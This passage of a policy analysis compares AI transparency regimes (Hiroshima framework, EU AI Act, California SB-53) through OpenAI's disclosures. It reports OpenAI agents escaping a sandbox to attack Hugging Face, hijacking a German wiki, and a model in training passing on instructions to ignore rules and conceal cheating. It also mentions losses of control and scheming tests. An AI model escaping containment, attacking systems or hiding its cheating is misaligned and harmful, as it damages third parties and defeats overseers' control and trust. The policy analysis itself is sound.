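Both arrangements may miss some developers. DeepSeek is ineligible for the Hiroshima framework and has no model on Epoch AI's list, even though its models compete with some that took far more compute. It may have crossed 10^25 FLOP since mid-2025. If it has not, the EU could reach it only by designating one of its models on the basis of capabilities or market impact. A Chinese compute threshold could also close part of this gap, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* notes that a group of influential Chinese scholars has proposed one. Chinese officials might then learn about the largest training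 runs in their country, but other governments would learn about them only if China shared the information.

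## What each arrangement reveals, to whom and when

OpenAI comes under all three main arrangements now in force. It files Hiroshima reports, provides models above the EU threshold, and publishes a safety framework under California's law. The disclosures required of it differ greatly among the three.

### Six kinds of information

The table below includes Biden's order because no federal duty has replaced it. The EU column describes a company that has signed the Code of Practice, and the California column describes a large frontier developer.

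| Information | Hiroshima framework | US order (2023–2025) | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a training run | Not requested | Commerce Department, for runs under way or planned | AI Office, within two weeks of the company knowing the model will cross 10^25 FLOP | Not requested |
| Amount of compute | Not requested | Commerce Department, at least whether it exceeded 10^26 FLOP | AI Office, as an estimate in the same notification | Not requested |
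| Security of model weights | The public, yearly, in general terms | Commerce Department, in answer to its survey | AI Office, about five weeks after the notification | The public, in a framework reviewed yearly |
| Test results | The public, yearly, but methods are enough | Commerce Department, for any tests already run | AI Office, before release | The public, in summary, by the day of release |
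| Governance | The public, yearly | Not listed | AI Office, about five weeks after the notification | The public, in the same framework |
| Incidents | The public, yearly, but procedures are enough | Not listed | AI Office, within days for the most serious | State officials, within 15 days for critical ones |
| Who checks | OECD staff, for eligibility, completeness and working links only | Nobody routinely, though the law allowed inspections | AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | Nobody routinely, though the Attorney General can sue |

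The arrangements differ as much in timing as in content. Suppose a large developer decides on 1 March 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It starts in May, releases the model on 1 December, and files a Hiroshima report every June. The developer would have to notify the AI Office by 15 March. Under the rule the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, it would have had to email the department by 15 April. California would require a public report by 1 December, although state officials might learn of the model earlier if the developer assessed the risks of using it internally. The first Hiroshima report after the release would appear in June 2028, 15 months after the decision, and the developer could omit the model.

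The difference is larger for model updates. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*, a developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of an existing model. A Hiroshima participant can wait until its next yearly report.

### How far version 2.0 overlaps with EU rules

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in version 2.0 with the AI Act and the Code of Practice. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter reported in an article for the OECD that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

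Taken literally, this means that about 46% of all the questions align (0.80 × 0.58). But the 58% may refer to the whole form, which has 31 numbered questions. 18 out of 31 is 58%, while 80% of the form would be about 25 questions, and no whole number out of 25 comes to 58%. The literal reading is still possible, because CeSIA may have counted the lettered follow-up questions separately. Either way, roughly half of the form aligns at least partly with the EU rules.

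Two arrangements can cover the same subject but call for different amounts of detail from a company. A mapping by subject can match a Hiroshima tick-box for red-teaming with the report that the AI Office receives before a release, even though the AI Office learns far more from the report. A single figure that combines strong and partial alignment hides such differences.

The percentages are also based on the OECD's questions, so they measure how much of the Hiroshima form deals with EU matters, but not how much of what the EU requires would appear in a Hiroshima report. The form has no question about training compute, but this does not lower either percentage, because CeSIA could compare only the questions that were on the form.

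Ségerie and Salter wanted to show that a company can reuse its EU paperwork for a Hiroshima report, and their comparison runs in the right direction for that purpose. They presented the Hiroshima framework as a complement to EU regulation. Their figures do not support the reverse claim, that a company with a Hiroshima report has done most of what the EU requires.

### OpenAI's Hiroshima report beside its other publications

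OpenAI's first Hiroshima report, from April 2025, is a good test of what readers gain from the reporting framework, because the company also publishes a lot elsewhere. It already published system cards for its main models. In May 2026 it added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the safety framework California requires and the public summary of the framework it prepared under the EU's Code of Practice.

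The most useful parts of OpenAI's Hiroshima report describe company routines that there is little reason to cover in a system card for a single model. OpenAI wrote that "a Deployment Safety Board established among OpenAI and Microsoft" reviewed launches in certain circumstances. It said that independent auditors examined its security at least once a year, and that it analysed the root causes of significant incidents. It also disclosed that it had not yet adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which it described as "currently under review for future alignment".

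The report adds much less about testing. Its most exact figures are for GPT-4o, which more than 100 outside red-teamers with backgrounds in 29 countries tested before its launch. OpenAI referred readers to that model's system card for details. It also named two outside groups that tested its o1 model. Apollo looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously. Those results were also in a system card. The transparency section ends with links to 12 such documents.

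Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited OpenAI with strong external testing and comparatively broad risk assessment. The company therefore had plenty to report on these subjects, but its Hiroshima report gave little detail, probably because OpenAI had already reported this work elsewhere.

Some answers give almost no information. When the OECD asked OpenAI whether it took part in projects to advance AI safety and tools for evaluating risk, OpenAI only referred back to its answer about watermarks and content labels. On the sources of its training data, it pointed to its system cards and said it kept the information general to protect trade secrets.

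A Hiroshima answer that only refers to another document can be no more informative than that document, which may contain little detail. In the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI listed its data sources as public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gave this description a score of zero for explaining how the company acquires its data.

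The document OpenAI wrote for California and the EU covers fewer subjects but is more exact about severe risks. In 2025 OpenAI told the OECD that a model with a "High" capability score needed safeguards before release, but did not describe what such a model could do. The later document describes three tiers of ability. A model reaches the second tier for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training. OpenAI has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation and says its approach to that risk is still exploratory.

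Legal duties may explain only part of this precision. The two documents are a year apart, and in the Hiroshima report OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, which already sorted models by capability. But a legal duty to describe thresholds makes it harder for a company to refer to another document instead.

OpenAI's Hiroshima report and its later framework differ little on the security of model weights. In the report, OpenAI wrote that only people whose roles required access had it. In the framework, it mentions multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. Neither document gives the number of people who can copy the weights or indicates whether anyone has tried to steal them.

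OpenAI gave no compute figure for any model in either document. In the later one, it names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its models with systemic risk, so the public can infer that OpenAI has models under the EU duty and that these should be on the Commission's missing list. OpenAI doesn't name the models.

Readers also cannot judge from these documents how well the company's internal bodies do their work. OpenAI says it will present material changes to the framework to a safety committee on the board of its nonprofit foundation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit is supervising the company less closely than OpenAI's restructuring agreements intended. It suspects that the nonprofit lacks the staff and access to supervise the company that closely. The group adds that much of the relevant information is not public, so its assessment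 is also uncertain.

### Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents

OpenAI told the OECD in 2025 that it tested unreleased models in restricted and monitored environments. In May 2026 it wrote, "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", which means that models run in isolation and cannot freely connect to the outside. In July its agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's public descriptions may have been accurate, since a restriction can exist and still fail, but readers had no way to tell how easily an agent could get around the restrictions.

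The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report and coverage in *Fortune*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this the next day. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model not yet released, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking requests.

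A smaller incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring of 2026, stayed hidden for much longer. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters revealed it in early September, and OpenAI officials had known about it but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

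The next table shows whom each channel could have informed about the two incidents.

| Channel | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hijacking of the wiki, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute notification to the EU | AI Office, but only about the models | AI Office, but only about the models |
| Serious incident report to the EU | AI Office, by 25 July, if the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably nobody, if the damage was minor |
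| Incident report to California | Nobody, since a state official said it was below the threshold | Probably nobody |
| Hiroshima report | The public, on 2 October, if OpenAI chose to mention it | The public, on 2 October, if OpenAI chose to mention it |
| Disclosure by the victim or the press | The public, on 16 July | The public, in early September |

The compute notification could still have been somewhat useful before the July attack. If the unreleased model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI intended it for the European market, the AI Office should have known it existed and could have asked how the company would test it. The notification itself would not have included anything about hacking tests.

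The Hiroshima report was poorly suited to both incidents. The OECD published OpenAI's second report on 2 October, more than ten weeks after the company's announcement about Hugging Face. A yearly report on procedures does not give prompt warning of incidents, and the OECD does not present it as doing so. It might help readers judge afterwards whether a company had followed its procedures, but only if those procedures were specific enough for readers to recognise a breach.

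In its 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that it shared information about incidents "when appropriate" and published posts about those with broader impact. It later decided that the wiki incident did not need disclosing. That decision was consistent with the report, so the OECD would have had no reason to remove OpenAI from the register for contradicting itself.

The EU's incident duty worked better in July. Commission officials said OpenAI told them before it told the public, so they knew by 21 July, four days before the deadline in the table. Hugging Face knew about the attack even earlier, but the EU's duty did not apply to it because it was the victim. In California, a victim could in principle alert the state before the developer works out what happened.

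The wiki incident exposes a different weakness, which is how much harm an incident must cause before anyone has to report it. California mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify how far a risk must have materialised as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. They define incidents more broadly than California does, as events that caused or could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. Under that definition, the attack on Hugging Face would clearly count, and the hijacking of the wiki probably would.

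### OpenAI's own incident reports

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary scheme for reporting misbehaviour by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the scheme covers unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. An incident does not need to have harmed anyone and can occur at any stage from development to public use. The scheme's scope is much broader than California's definition of a critical safety incident, and it seems to cover the hijacking of the wiki.

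Under the scheme, employees can flag a possible incident, OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it, and the company decides whether to publish a report. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face attack on a separate track for large, complex investigations, particularly those involving other organisations.

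A legal duty limited to serious harm would miss the incidents in the first six reports, because none had significant consequences. In one case, a model put a document on the internet and then cited it as a source. In another, during training, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal cheating. Such behaviour could be dangerous in a more capable model.

The scheme's weakness is that OpenAI decides what to publish. The company had acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after others reported them. It also warned that the six cases were an initial, incomplete set. California's investigation brought out a count of more than 80 losses of control. That count may use a different definition, so it doesn't show that OpenAI withheld 74 reportable cases, but it is a reason not to treat the published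 cases as a measure of how often such incidents happen.

### The case for public reports

The strongest argument for publishing reports is that many people with different knowledge can use them. A journalist may notice a company's broken promise, and a customer may notice that an important safeguard is missing. The comparison between OpenAI's Hiroshima report and its later framework is possible only because both are public.

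Companies can also learn from each other. The OECD counts concrete examples from peers among the main benefits of the first reports. In the 2026 reports, organisations that assess whole AI systems say they analyse possible threats to the system, review its architecture and study the work process around an agent. A company writing its first policy on agents could adopt these methods, but it would not see them if organisations sent the descriptions only to a regulator.

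Business contributors to OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* add that governments can combine and compare standardised public reports. They liken the Hiroshima framework to the risk disclosures of large financial institutions, and argue that a voluntary scheme can adapt to new technology more easily than a legal duty. The comparison is too generous, because banks disclose risks under binding rules, and auditors and supervisors examine their accounts.

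Publication also allows outsiders to dispute a company's account. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue" because OpenAI had given them a hacking task and the means to carry it out. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's flawed test environment. These explanations call for different remedies. If only a regulator had received OpenAI's account, few people could have questioned it. Public statements can also be used against a company in court, as in California's lawsuit.

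### The case for confidential reports

An official who wants to judge how well a company protects its model weights may need to know where it stores them, who can copy them and which attacks have nearly succeeded. Publishing these details would make theft easier. Publishing advance notice of a training run could also help competitors plan their own releases.

Organisations have to leave such details out of their Hiroshima reports. The EU's arrangement suits these details better because the AI Office can receive an unredacted framework and ask follow-up questions.

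Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. A developer that publishes a failed safety test risks losing customers and being sued, while one that tells an official in confidence at least avoids bad publicity. But if the official can fine the company, it still has a reason to hide the failure. Who receives the report is therefore another of Wei and Heim's design questions, along with whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after they report.

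A company can also promise to report to a government in confidence without any legal duty to do so. For example, Google DeepMind's safety framework says the company will "aim to share" relevant information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing would help to make frontier AI safer (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The company would first have to judge that the risk met this standard and then that telling the authorities would help, whereas a compute threshold leaves much less to a developer's judgement. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework from Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents.

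The main drawback of confidentiality is that nobody else can step in if officials lack the staff to read a report or the will to act on it. The public also cannot tell whether a regulator has received the reports it should have, as with the EU's unpublished notifications and the American survey of 2024.

Governments can avoid some of these drawbacks by giving regulators the full material and the public a shorter version. The AI Office can read OpenAI's full safety framework, while everyone else gets the public summary. California's rule on redacted passages has a similar effect. A regulator could also receive information immediately and publish it later. The size of a training run, for example, is much less commercially sensitive once the model is on sale than while it is still secret.

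Incidents are harder to divide this way because secrecy can be a security risk. An early public account of an attack may help other attackers, but potential victims need it to protect themselves. OpenAI gave this need as a reason for publishing preliminary findings on Hugging Face before its investigation was complete. The AI Office, too, would have had to tell the public to warn every company vulnerable to the same kind of attack.
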